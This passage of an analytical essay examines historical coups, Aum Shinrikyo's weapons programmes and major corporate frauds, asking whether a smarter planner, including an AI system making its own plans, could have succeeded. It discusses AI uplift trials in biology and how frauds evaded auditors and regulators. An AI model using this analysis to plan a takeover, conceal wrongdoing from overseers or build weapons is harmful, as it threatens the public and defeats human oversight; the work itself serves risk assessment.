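The plotters of Turkey's 2016 coup attempt misjudged how many colleagues would join once it had started. A more accurate estimate would not have won them more support, because Akar and the other commanders would still have opposed the coup, as would the opposition parties. Luck also mattered that night, especially in Erdoğan's escape, so it is uncertain whether a better planner with the same colleagues would have succeeded. Most likely, such a planner would have seen how few of them were willing to join and given up the idea.

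### South Korea, December 2024

Yoon Suk Yeol was trying to extend power he already held. In *Two Years Since the 3 December Martial Law*, the Korean journalist Han Su-hyeon (2026) recounts that the court that first tried Yoon's prime minister, Han Duck-soo, called the declaration of martial law a "self-coup". Rabinowitz criticises Singh for counting a similar event, the Ghanaian ruler Acheampong's 1975 purge of officers, as a coup. But Yoon faced the same problem as other plotters, because he needed soldiers and police to act against an elected parliament.

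Yoon's defence minister took part in the attempt, as did the national police chief and the generals in charge of special forces, military counterintelligence and the defence of the capital. Yoon announced martial law on television shortly before 10:30 p.m. on 3 December. Around 1,900 police officers blocked the entrances to the National Assembly, according to a timeline on I-CONnect, a constitutional law blog, and more than 200 soldiers arrived around midnight. The Assembly was the obvious target because the constitution obliges a president to lift martial law if a majority of Assembly members demands it.

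Some lawmakers climbed over the walls. By about one in the morning, 190 of the 300 members, including some from Yoon's own party, had reached the chamber, and all 190 voted to end martial law. The soldiers withdrew soon afterwards, and the cabinet lifted the decree before dawn.

The best evidence about the soldiers comes from the trial of five senior commanders, whom a Seoul court sentenced in September 2026 to between nine and 18 years in prison. *Martial Law Commanders All Get Prison Terms*, a Korean report by the journalist Choi Ki-chul (2026), describes the court's findings. Yoon ordered Lee Jin-woo, the head of the Capital Defense Command, to have lawmakers carried out of the chamber one at a time. Lee passed on an order to drag them out, but his troops did not do it. Lee had told them to go unarmed, and the army chief of staff had forbidden special forces to use tasers or blank rounds.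 The judges gave both men some credit for these limits, but attributed the absence of direct force in Lee's case to field commanders and soldiers who carried out their tasks passively and to citizens who resisted. *South Korea's Impeachment Tests*, by the legal scholar Kwak (2025), also lists the troops' "hesitant, lukewarm" response among the reasons martial law failed.

As in Moscow, soldiers had reason to exaggerate their reluctance afterwards. A Seoul court sentenced several lower-ranking officers to between five and 12 years in August 2026 and acquitted others, according to *Heavy sentences for former officers* (2026) in the newspaper Seoul Shinmun. But here we have more than the soldiers' word, because the lawmakers got into the building and finished their vote while troops were inside.

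Yoon also judged badly. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 an appeals court sentenced him to 23 years after finding that he had approved drone flights into North Korea, hoping to provoke a response that would justify martial law. North Korea protested but did not attack, and Yoon declared martial law anyway. He also did little to win over his cabinet. Several ministers testified that he simply informed them of the decision, and Kim reports that nine others received their summons too late or not at all.

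The courts differ somewhat on how good the planning was. According to Financial News (2026), the judges who sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment in February 2026 for leading an insurrection thought the plan was not very precise and noted that most of it had failed. The judges in the commanders' case found that the counterintelligence chief, Yeo In-hyung, had prepared for a long time. His notes included a list of 14 people to arrest, and much of what happened that night matched the notes. So some parts of the operation had detailed plans, but nobody carried them through.

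Yoon denies that he meant to disable the Assembly. His lawyers say he wanted to alert the public to the opposition's obstruction of the government. If that were true, he would not have attempted to seize power, and there would be no execution failure to explain. The trial court rejected this defence. ABC News' *South Korean prosecutor seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon* (2026) reports the court's finding that he had used troops and police to establish unchecked rule for a "considerable time". Prosecutors are now asking for the death penalty, and the appeals court will rule on 26 January 2027.

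Better planning might have delayed the vote, but Yoon needed martial law to last. That would have required soldiers and police to keep using force against lawmakers and crowds, and they were already holding back on the first night. A planner can give soldiers better orders without making them more willing to obey. The main bottleneck was therefore social, and Yoon's largest error was believing that a president's authority would overcome it.

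The officials who complied make the case more worrying than this verdict suggests. The police chief, Cho Ji-ho, told the appeals court that he regretted not opposing his orders, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026). In November the Supreme Court sent Han Duck-soo's case back for retrial but agreed that he had taken part in the insurrection once martial law was in force. Among other things, he had pressed ministers to sign the decree, as Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court overturns ruling, orders retrial* (2026) reports. In Seoul, as in Moscow, most people at the top went along, and the plotters' trouble began further down, among those who would have had to use force.

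### A coup that worked: Ghana, June 1979

A coup can succeed without being better planned than those that fail, which suggests that poor planning is not the main reason for failure. In Ghana, Flight Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings led a small mutiny on 15 May 1979 that failed within hours. At his trial before a military court, he spoke about corruption and the hardship of ordinary soldiers, and he became popular in the ranks. On 4 June soldiers broke into his cell and freed him. He called for support on the radio and took power that day.

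The government of General Fred Akuffo had the senior officers and the formal chain of command on its side. The army commander, Major General Odartey-Wellington, organised a counterattack and died in the fighting. By the end of the day, a council of young officers and soldiers under Rawlings had replaced the government. The new rulers executed eight senior officers, three of them former heads of state, before handing power to an elected government in September.

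Rawlings had far fewer resources than the Soviet committee or Yoon. He was a junior officer whose previous attempt had recently failed, and he is unlikely to have planned the day in detail from a cell. But many soldiers were ready to act for him before they knew who would win, so Singh's theory explains only part of the coup. Expectations about who would win mattered once the fighting had begun and both sides were appealing to undecided units, but the men who opened the cell probably acted out of anger at their commanders. The coup is also an exception in Singh's data, where junior officers usually fail, though it fits his observation that coups from below are more likely to become bloody.

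Running the test in reverse clearly rules out planning as what the other plotters most needed, because the coup succeeded with very little of it. More soldiers were willing to fight for Rawlings on 4 June than on 15 May, though he had not become a better strategist in between.

### Whether predicting people is a cognitive skill

Singh's theory also gives a reason to doubt this division between cognitive and social obstacles. If officers join the side they expect to win, a plotter who can predict and shape their expectations can use intelligence to overcome a social obstacle. The second officer in the table joins if he is 65% sure that the first will join, but stays loyal if he is only 55% sure. A well-timed argument might raise his confidence that much, and finding it takes intelligence. Yeltsin's supporters had much less force than the committee, and on Singh's account they won largely because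 they were better at influencing what people believed.

The objection is right about close cases, and there may be many of them, but the same cases also show that such skill has limits. One is that listeners can sometimes check what they are told. In Berlin on 20 July 1944, the officers who had tried to kill Hitler assured their colleagues that the whole army had joined them, and for some hours many believed it. Then Joseph Goebbels announced on the radio that Hitler was alive. The plotters kept giving the same assurances, but, as Orbach puts it, "it just didn't sound credible". Yeltsin may also have owed less to skill than Singh suggests, since he had just won an election and the plotters had not. Rabinowitz argues more generally that a government's popularity or illegitimacy may decide which messages people will believe.

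Some people also do not choose sides based on who they expect to win. The Japanese officers who obeyed their emperor and the Ghanaian officers who arrested the plotters in 1967 seem to have been like this. A good enough planner might still persuade such people, but it would have to change what they valued, which is much harder than changing their guess about who was winning. The planner's opponents would also be trying to shape expectations. Its skill would help most against opponents who were much less skilled, or who did not yet know that a contest had begun.

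Predicting who will join a coup requires information that people may not have shared with anyone. An officer can keep his opinion of the government to himself for years, and he may not know what he would do in front of a crowd until he faces one. The Turkish plotters could have found out for certain what Akar would say only by asking him, and asking in advance would have exposed the plot. A cleverer planner might have guessed from his record that he would refuse, but that would mainly have been a reason not to try.

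## Terrorist weapons programmes: skill that money and documents did not supply

A coup needs thousands of soldiers and officials to obey, but about a dozen people can carry out a secret weapons programme. If other people's refusal were the only serious obstacle to plots, a small, rich and loyal group should do well. Aum Shinrikyo, the sect behind the 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, was such a group. It tried repeatedly in the early 1990s to attack people with biological weapons, but is not known to have harmed anyone with them.

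### What Aum had and what it achieved

Shoko Asahara founded Aum as a yoga studio in the mid-1980s. By 1995, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, it had about 10,000 members and two dozen properties in Japan, and offices in three other countries. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and then done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. Asahara preached that an apocalypse was coming. The sect seems to have decided to hasten it after the 1990 parliamentary election, in which Aum spent heavily and won very few votes.

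Much of what we know about the biological programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The team, led by former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, interviewed former leaders of the sect, some of them on death row. Japanese investigators had concentrated on the chemical weapons, which had killed people, and apparently nobody had questioned the leaders in detail about the biological ones. The evidence is therefore largely what prisoners remembered well over a decade later. Bleek worked on the early stages of the same project, so his analysis is not a fully independent check on it.

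Aum's chemical programme ran alongside the biological one and eventually replaced it. Zanders (2016), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, counts three indiscriminate releases of nerve agent within about a year. The first, an attempt on the leader of a rival religious group in March 1994, failed. The second killed seven people in the town of Matsumoto that June. The third, in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killed 13 and injured more than 5,500. (The usual toll of 14 includes a woman who died of her injuries in 2020.)

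The subway attack was a mass murder, but it failed as a plot. Japanese courts found that its immediate purpose was to head off a police raid that the leaders expected, but the police raided the sect's premises two days later, and the attack did not bring about the apocalypse. A weapon can kill many people without giving its users control over anything, and a takeover requires control.

### Hierarchy, secrecy and the choice of staff

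Published explanations for the biological failure are mostly about how the sect was organised. Its top leaders did much of the daily work themselves, which kept knowledge of the programme within a small circle. Bleek adds that earlier crimes, including murders, had bound this circle together and made it hard for anyone in it to leave. Unlike the coup plotters in Moscow and Seoul, Asahara could count on the people who had to act.

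But he could not count on them to tell him the truth. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), an account of the study's launch, reports that the leaders often exaggerated the progress of their own projects to win his favour. So the one man who could stop or redirect the work had a poor idea of how it was going. The leaders also used their first biological product even though the sect's own test had clearly shown no effect.

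The sect's secrecy damaged its weapons programme more than the police did. In the autumn of 1990 the police, who knew nothing about the weapons, arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The sect took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its facilities, and the biological work did not resume until 1992. Danzig called paranoia "an important disruptive factor" in such programmes. Fear of leaving a trail also kept the sect from getting what it needed through the channels ordinary laboratories use. The police were, in the study's phrase, "remarkably lax". They collected samples after neighbours complained about one of the sect's buildings, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

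The head of the biological programme was a scientist, but he had trained in a different branch of microbiology from the one the work required. At the launch Danzig said that such work takes "a hands-on feel", which this man lacked, but he thought that someone with the right formal training could do the chemical work largely from written instructions. If he was right, the same sect, with the same money, leader and habits, got further where the work depended less on feel. This comparison within one organisation is better evidence than the biological failure alone, though the two programmes were also run by different people and received the leaders' attention at different times.

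Bleek also cites Aum's short attention span. Members looked into plasma guns and giant orbiting mirrors, and several visited the Nikola Tesla archive in Serbia to read about machines that could supposedly cause earthquakes. He concludes that Aum struggled as much because it bungled the work as because the task was difficult, and that later groups may be less inept.

### Tacit knowledge

The head of the programme lacked *tacit knowledge*, skill that people learn by practice and from other practitioners, and that written instructions do not convey. The classic example comes from the sociologist Harry Collins, who in the 1970s followed laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser whose design was already in print. He found none that had succeeded from published sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who had already built the laser.

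Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi brought the idea into the study of weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). The American nuclear weapons designers they interviewed described a craft that newcomers learned from experienced colleagues over years. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if a whole generation stopped practising the craft, their successors would have to reinvent part of it, even with the documents left behind. They also pointed out that later nuclear states struggled for years, even though they knew a bomb was possible and some had information from earlier programmes. This is weaker evidence, because those states were often short of materials as well.

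*Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) made a similar argument about biological weapons. The American and Soviet programmes had far more information and expertise than any terrorist group, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that success also depended on "intangible factors" in how people organised and managed the work. A later book of the same name (2014) has chapters on the American programme's "operational failure" and the Soviet programme's "failed integration". The same factors held back smaller programmes, including South Africa's and Aum's.

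Secrecy makes the problem worse, because tacit knowledge passes between people who work side by side, and a covert programme has to limit who works with whom. Any outsider who could teach the plotters could also report them, so they can't freely invite a visitor for a month as an open laboratory can. They have to find a teacher they trust or learn by trial and error.

Lack of practical skill is a logistical bottleneck, but it is also partly a social one, because the usual way to overcome it is through other people. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book divides the obstacles differently, into organisation, management, outside factors, and the acquisition and use of specialised knowledge. Aum's exaggerated progress reports belong under management. They involved both Asahara's false belief and other people's reasons for encouraging it.

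Tacit knowledge can also become too convenient an explanation. Unless someone can say which skill was missing, any failure by people who had the documents can be blamed on it. *Bioweapons proliferation*, an article on science studies and public policy, argues that existing versions of the concept are too crude for judging which groups are dangerous. The rarity of attacks doesn't prove much either. In 2008 an American commission predicted that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction, most likely a biological one, by 2013 (Adalja 2015, *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*). No mass-casualty biological attack happened in that time, perhaps because the barrier held, or perhaps because very few groups tried.

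### Would better planning have been enough?

Bleek calls Aum's biological failure overdetermined, meaning that it had several causes, each probably sufficient by itself. Overcoming any one of them would therefore probably not have been enough for the sect to succeed.

A calculation shows why this matters for the counterfactual test. Suppose a project must get past four independent obstacles and has a 20% chance at each. Its overall chance is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16%. If an adviser removes one obstacle, the overall chance rises only to 0.8%. Raising the chance at all four to 80% would bring it to about 41%. A general improvement in competence therefore helps a project like this far more than correcting one mistake.

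The figures are invented, and Aum's obstacles were not independent, since inexperience contributed to several of them. Still, the answer to the test is fairly clear for human planners. A better planner with the same people and the same few years would probably have failed too, or would have given up on biology, as Asahara eventually did. According to Bleek, Asahara came to believe that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

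The test is harder to apply here than to a coup, which is over in a day or two. Over several years, planning partly determines who works on a project and what they learn, so holding people and skills fixed excludes some of the changes a good planner would make. The main bottleneck was a lack of practical skill, but bad judgement helped keep the sect from recognising that lack.

### Persistence and the erosion of the barrier

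Some readers of the Danzig study drew a much less comforting lesson from it. In Security Debrief's *A retrospective look at chem bio terrorism* (2011), Steven Bucci, a former Pentagon official, argues that only luck and Aum's strange internal dynamics prevented far greater harm. Danzig stressed how often Aum returned to the project after failing. He compared the world's position to Russian roulette, because most cults with bizarre ideas turn out to be harmless, but then one turns out to be dangerous.

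Even if well-resourced plotters usually fail, the danger from all of them together can be large. Suppose each serious attempt has a 2% chance of success. Any one group will almost certainly fail, and a historian who studies it will find plenty of reasons why. But among 50 such groups, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

Aum also learned to some extent. It shifted its efforts from the biological programme, which had produced nothing, to the chemical programme, whose attacks grew deadlier within a year. RAND's *Knowing How Terrorist Groups Learn and Adapt Can Aid Counterterrorism Efforts* (2005) announced a study that treated Aum as one of five cases of organisational learning, alongside groups such as the Provisional IRA and Hezbollah. But learning requires feedback, and an attack that harms nobody gives little indication of which obstacle caused the failure.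 Subordinates who hide bad news remove much of the remaining information. This may be why the biological programme improved so little despite years of persistence.

New tools might also make the missing skills easier to get. Revill and Jefferson (2023) argue that information technology has already eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, objects that people use "tacit knowledge" to refer to very different skills. Some are manual routines that a beginner can learn in days or weeks. Others, such as working out why an experiment has failed in a way nobody has documented, take years. Jia and colleagues accept that the need for this expert judgement is a real barrier, but they think security experts rely too much on beginners' lack of manual skills.

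Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* argues that the skill barrier is real because people learn laboratory work through hands-on mentorship rather than reading. Universities train large numbers of competent laboratory workers every year, which suggests that most people can learn the basic skills. But those students have teachers, open laboratories and colleagues to ask, while a secret group has few or none of these. Researchers can test whether an AI model can stand in for the teacher.

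### Trials of AI help with laboratory work

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading language models (the AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks, with no human guidance beyond safety training. The staff who assessed their work did not know which group each participant was in.

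The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so the models made no detectable difference on this measure. They may still have helped a little. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant, and its members tended to get further through the steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

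So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if the models had doubled the odds of finishing. The result is stronger evidence against a very large effect on these tasks than it is evidence of no effect.

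Both groups also named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that watching someone do the work helps people pick up tacit knowledge. But more than half of the participants succeeded with the internet alone on one task that experts had expected to be hard without a mentor.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. One task began with a choice that people could make entirely at a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 members of the AI group as choosing correctly, and only 12 of these completed the task, so poor hands-on skill looked like the main problem. The notebooks showed that only 29 had gone on to use a correct approach, and many of the others had followed bad advice from the models. The success rate at the hands-on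 stage may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

Bad advice is a cognitive bottleneck, which better models can remove, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. The 41% is an upper estimate, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better with their hands. Even so, the trial no longer looks like clear evidence that a lack of practical skill held the novices back.

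AI has helped much more with work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets of tasks with expert scores. The models often did better still when working alone, so the human users seem to have been holding them back. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall) describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that professional scientists use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

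These trials tested beginners, whereas Aum's staff had degrees and years to practise. They lacked something closer to expert judgement. The newest evidence on whether AI has such judgement comes from a test by the start-up Gamow Labs. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to a point of decision and asked them what to do next. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the marking criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge, so their weakness may be in knowing what to attend to. That skill is a large part of what an experienced scientist contributes, but developers may be able to train AI agents in it.

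### What developers and officials conclude

AI companies and governments remain concerned about biological risk despite the weak trial results. Hong and colleagues note that both rank AI's effect on this risk among the most important emerging dangers to study. In May 2025 Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the Cambridge trial, under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help to people with basic technical training. In September 2026 Chivers reported new warnings from specialists, including a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*.

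Developers' own tests rarely settle the matter, because most stop at written plans. The AI company Reflection describes a small trial of this sort in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). It concedes that the result was not statistically significant and that the trial did not capture tacit knowledge, laboratory skill or access to materials. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models. Earlier laboratory trials elsewhere were very small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one with eight participants, which found no evidence that AI helped, and another with ten, which favoured the AI group but was too small to be conclusive.

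The Cambridge trial remains the best evidence on hands-on work, but the models it tested are more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against reading it as an estimate of the worst case. It also gave every participant a fully equipped laboratory, so it did not test whether they could set one up. It did not test any of Aum's organisational failings either. An honest adviser, human or machine, would still have had to persuade leaders who used a weapon after their own test had shown no effect. An AI system making its own plans might not share those leaders' illusions, but it would still need someone or something to do the physical work.

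## Corporate frauds: keeping a false account going

A coup is over within days, but a corporate fraud can last for decades if people keep believing a false account of the business. It doesn't need soldiers willing to use force. Its victims even help it, because they think they are investing their savings or buying a blood test.

A false account is hard to keep going because it has to stay consistent with facts that other people can check. A company that falsely claims to have a million euros in a bank is also making claims about the bank's records and about its own ability to pay bills tomorrow. Every new set of financial statements adds more such claims, and a single comparison with an independent source can disprove them. Bernard Madoff and the companies Theranos, Wirecard and FTX all kept up false accounts for years before the frauds collapsed.

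### Madoff: decades of success, then no cash

Madoff, a New York stockbroker and former chairman of the NASDAQ stock market, told clients he invested their money in shares and options. He admitted in his plea statement, published by CBS News, that for many years he had invested none of it. He kept it in a bank account and used it to pay for clients' withdrawals. This is a Ponzi scheme, in which the supposed profits of earlier investors come from the deposits of later ones.

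Prosecutors said Bernard Madoff's fraud began no later than the 1980s. According to the charges in the Justice Department's *United States of America v. Bernard L. Madoff* (2009), statements for about 4,800 accounts showed $64.8 billion at the end of November 2008, but the firm held only a small fraction of that. Most of the $64.8 billion was made-up profit. Clients lost $17.5 billion in deposits, according to Financial Advisor's *Madoff bankruptcy costs top $1 billion six years after fraud*.

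Few people seem to have known everything. In the criminal complaint, FBI agent Cacioppi reports that two senior employees said Madoff ran the investment business from a separate floor, kept the firm's financial statements under lock and key, and was "cryptic" about the business. They thought it managed between $8 billion and $15 billion. Madoff had told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment firms, that it managed $17.1 billion for at most 25 clients. Neither figure was close to the total on the clients' statements. Madoff could not produce all the paperwork alone, so he hired back-office staff, many with little experience of the industry, who generated the false statements. In 2014 a jury found five former employees guilty of helping him.

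A Ponzi scheme becomes harder to sustain as it ages. Suppose clients have deposited $100 million and the manager reports a false return of 10% a year. Each year clients withdraw 10% of their stated balance, and new clients deposit the same amount. The cash stays at $100 million, but the stated balance grows by 10% a year, so new deposits must grow by 10% a year too. After 24 years the statements show about $985 million, and the scheme collapses if clients ask for much more than a tenth of that balance at once.

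During the financial crisis of 2008, many of Madoff's clients asked to withdraw their money. By early December they had requested about $7 billion, or 11% of the total on their statements, but he had only between $200 million and $300 million left. On 10 December he told the two senior employees that the business was "basically, a giant Ponzi scheme". The FBI arrested him the next day.

No overseer had caught Madoff, although several had been warned. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz 2009), by the SEC's inspector general at the time, lists six substantial complaints. The most detailed reached the SEC in three versions between 2000 and 2005, and the last version gave about 30 reasons to think Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme. In another case, SEC examiners came across internal emails from an investment firm whose staff had worked out from public information that the exchanges did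 not handle enough options for Madoff to be trading on the scale he claimed.

The SEC examined Madoff three times and investigated him twice but never checked his trades with an independent party. In 1992 its staff wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, which tracks share ownership, but got them from Madoff instead. In 2004 and 2005 two SEC offices examined him at the same time, and one learned of the other's examination from Madoff. When a financial institution that supposedly handled his trades reported no activity in his account, nobody followed up. ABC News' *SEC mishandled Madoff probes, agency watchdog says* recounts that Madoff thought it was "game over" when investigators asked for his account number at the depository, and was astonished when they did nothing with it.

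Kotz found no evidence of corruption. The examiners were inexperienced, looked for a different offence and accepted implausible answers. Their visits also helped Madoff, who told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him. Private firms with no power to demand documents saw the same warning signs and decided not to invest.

### Theranos: a device that did not work

Theranos, a Californian company that Elizabeth Holmes founded in 2003, claimed that it could run hundreds of blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. It raised more than $700 million from investors, who valued it at about $9 billion at its peak. Its own device could perform only about a dozen kinds of test, and those unreliably, so the company ran most tests on other firms' machines. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for the appeals court, called the promise a "mirage", according to CBS News' *Appeals court upholds convictions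 of Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes*.

Theranos had more trouble than Madoff hiding its fraud from employees, because its laboratory staff could see the device fail. Two of them, Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, raised their concerns inside the company and resigned in 2014. Shultz's grandfather, the former secretary of state George Shultz, sat on the board and at first took the company's side. Although the company's lawyers threatened them, Cheung and Tyler Shultz alerted regulators and spoke to John Carreyrou of the *Wall Street Journal*, whose first article appeared in October 2015. Federal inspectors then found problems in the laboratory that put patients at risk, and in 2016 Theranos withdrew two years of results from its device. The company dissolved in 2018, 15 years after it began.

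The board included former cabinet members and military commanders but hardly anyone who understood blood testing. Several large investors put in money without the obvious check of having an independent expert test the device. Juries convicted Holmes and her business partner, Ramesh Balwani, of fraud in 2022. *USA v. Holmes* (2025) upheld the convictions and an order to repay $452 million.

### Wirecard: missing balances and a hostile regulator

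Wirecard, a payments company, joined Germany's main share index in 2018. Much of its reported profit came from partner companies in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines, which supposedly processed card payments on its behalf. According to the indictment, managers had falsified the accounts since 2015 and defrauded banks of €3.1 billion (summarised in BTA, *Germany Trial*, 2024). The company went bankrupt in June 2020, after €1.9 billion supposedly held in the Philippines turned out not to exist (Baker McKenzie, *Wirecard board members liable for EUR 140 million*, 2025).

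Reporters at the *Financial Times* had been questioning Wirecard's accounts since 2015. In early 2019, they reported that staff in Singapore seemed to have forged contracts, citing documents from a company lawyer there. The German financial regulator, BaFin, responded by banning new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months. It also filed a criminal complaint against two of the reporters, whom it suspected of helping speculators to manipulate the market. Prosecutors later dropped the case. BaFin's suspicion was plausible, since short sellers do profit from bad news, but it investigated the critics before establishing whether they were right. Investors could easily take this as a sign that the company was sound, much as the SEC's visits had reassured Madoff's clients.

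The reporters kept publishing, and Wirecard hired the accounting firm KPMG to clear its name. In April 2020 KPMG said it could not confirm that the partner business was real. Wirecard's regular auditor, EY, had approved the accounts for about ten years. For part of that time, EY had relied on documents from a trustee and Wirecard instead of asking the bank that supposedly held the money. When EY finally asked the two Philippine banks named in the latest documents, they replied that the documents were false.

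Who knew about the fraud is still disputed. Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, told the Munich court that he had "no knowledge" of it, according to The Irish Times' *Braun tells German court he had no knowledge of fraud* (2023). He says the partner business was real and that a group around Jan Marsalek, the second-in-command, diverted its profits. The Irish Times' *Wirecard trial shows the risks of slow legal process* (2026) notes that Marsalek's flight to Russia has made this claim harder to settle. But another defendant, Oliver Bellenhaus, has confirmed the main charges. In September 2026 the presiding judge called Braun's account "speculation" and said the court had found no sign of a real partner business, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*. After more than 300 days of hearings, the court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, as Rhein-Zeitung's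 *Wirecard* (2026) reports.

### FTX: a run by customers

Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019, and investors valued it at $32 billion in January 2022. Customers believed FTX was holding their deposits, but much of the money had gone to Alameda Research, a trading firm Bankman-Fried also controlled. Reuters' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction* (2026) puts the sum stolen from customers at $8 billion.

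On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that a large part of Alameda's assets was a token that FTX had created. Four days later the head of Binance, a rival exchange, announced that it would sell its holdings of the token. Customers rushed to withdraw their money. On 7 November Bankman-Fried wrote on Twitter that FTX and its assets were "fine", and the next day the exchange stopped processing withdrawals. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, about three and a half years after it opened.

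The run on FTX was a coordination game, like the officers' choice in a coup. A customer who expects others to withdraw should withdraw before the money is gone. Even an honest bank can fail this way, because it lends out most of its deposits, but an exchange that had kept every customer's deposit could have paid them all. FTX had not, so false reassurance could only delay the moment when it needed money it did not have.

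Only a few people knew where the deposits had gone. Three of them, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, pleaded guilty and testified against Bankman-Fried in 2023. Their testimony helped to convict him, but the fraud had already been exposed by then. A judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. AP (2026) reports that the appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026 and said the evidence proved he had reassured customers while moving billions of dollars for his own use and falsifying records.

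FTX was based in the Bahamas, where most American financial rules did not apply to it. Its investors included well-known funds, but they did not insist on an independent board that might have asked where customers' deposits were.

### Who exposes frauds

Clients asking for their money back brought down Madoff and FTX, while employees and reporters did most to expose Theranos and Wirecard. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined the reported frauds in large American companies between 1996 and 2004. It concluded that detecting fraud "takes a village", rather than depending mainly on the investors, auditors and SEC who seem responsible for it.

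In Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?* (2010), 64 of 216 frauds came to light through the company's own governance and 152 through other people. The study counts employees who speak out in the second group. The table shows who exposed those 152 frauds.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 15% |
| Analysts | 14% |
| Media | 13% |
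| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 11% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Clients or competitors | 5% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| A law firm | 3% |

Even the largest group, employees, exposed only about 26 of the frauds, or an eighth of the full sample. A fraudster who could reliably fool every auditor and the SEC would have prevented at most 18% of the exposures in the table. The rest came from people with different information and different reasons to look, so a fraudster had to deceive several groups.

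Many of these people had good reasons to keep quiet. Of the employees identified by name in the study, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. Auditors who exposed a fraud were more likely to lose clients. Financial rewards can encourage people to come forward despite these risks. In an earlier draft, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) found that rewards for exposing frauds against the government affected detection without producing more frivolous lawsuits. In 2010 the US Congress created similar rewards for people who report securities fraud, so employees may expose a larger share of frauds today.

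The newest statistics are in *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), which covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for investigators. Tips exposed 43% of the cases, and more than half of the tips came from employees, according to the association's announcement in Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026). Employees' tips therefore exposed more than a fifth of all cases. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it.

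These are mostly much smaller crimes than Madoff's. Occupational fraud is cheating the organisation you work for, for example by stealing from it. The median loss was $104,000, but a few very large cases raise the average to about $1.46 million. The sample includes only frauds that somebody discovered and an examiner investigated, so the 12-month figure doesn't cover frauds that are still running.

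### What a better planner could have changed

The counterfactual test depends on what counts as success. The answers below count a fraud as successful only if it was never exposed, so Madoff's failed. If he only wanted to live as a rich and respected man, it worked for most of his career, since he was 70 when it collapsed.

A better planner could probably have delayed exposure in all four cases. Madoff gave SEC staff contradictory answers and sent out inconsistent figures. Holmes and Balwani could have treated worried employees better. Such mistakes are cognitive, and a more intelligent planner would make fewer of them.

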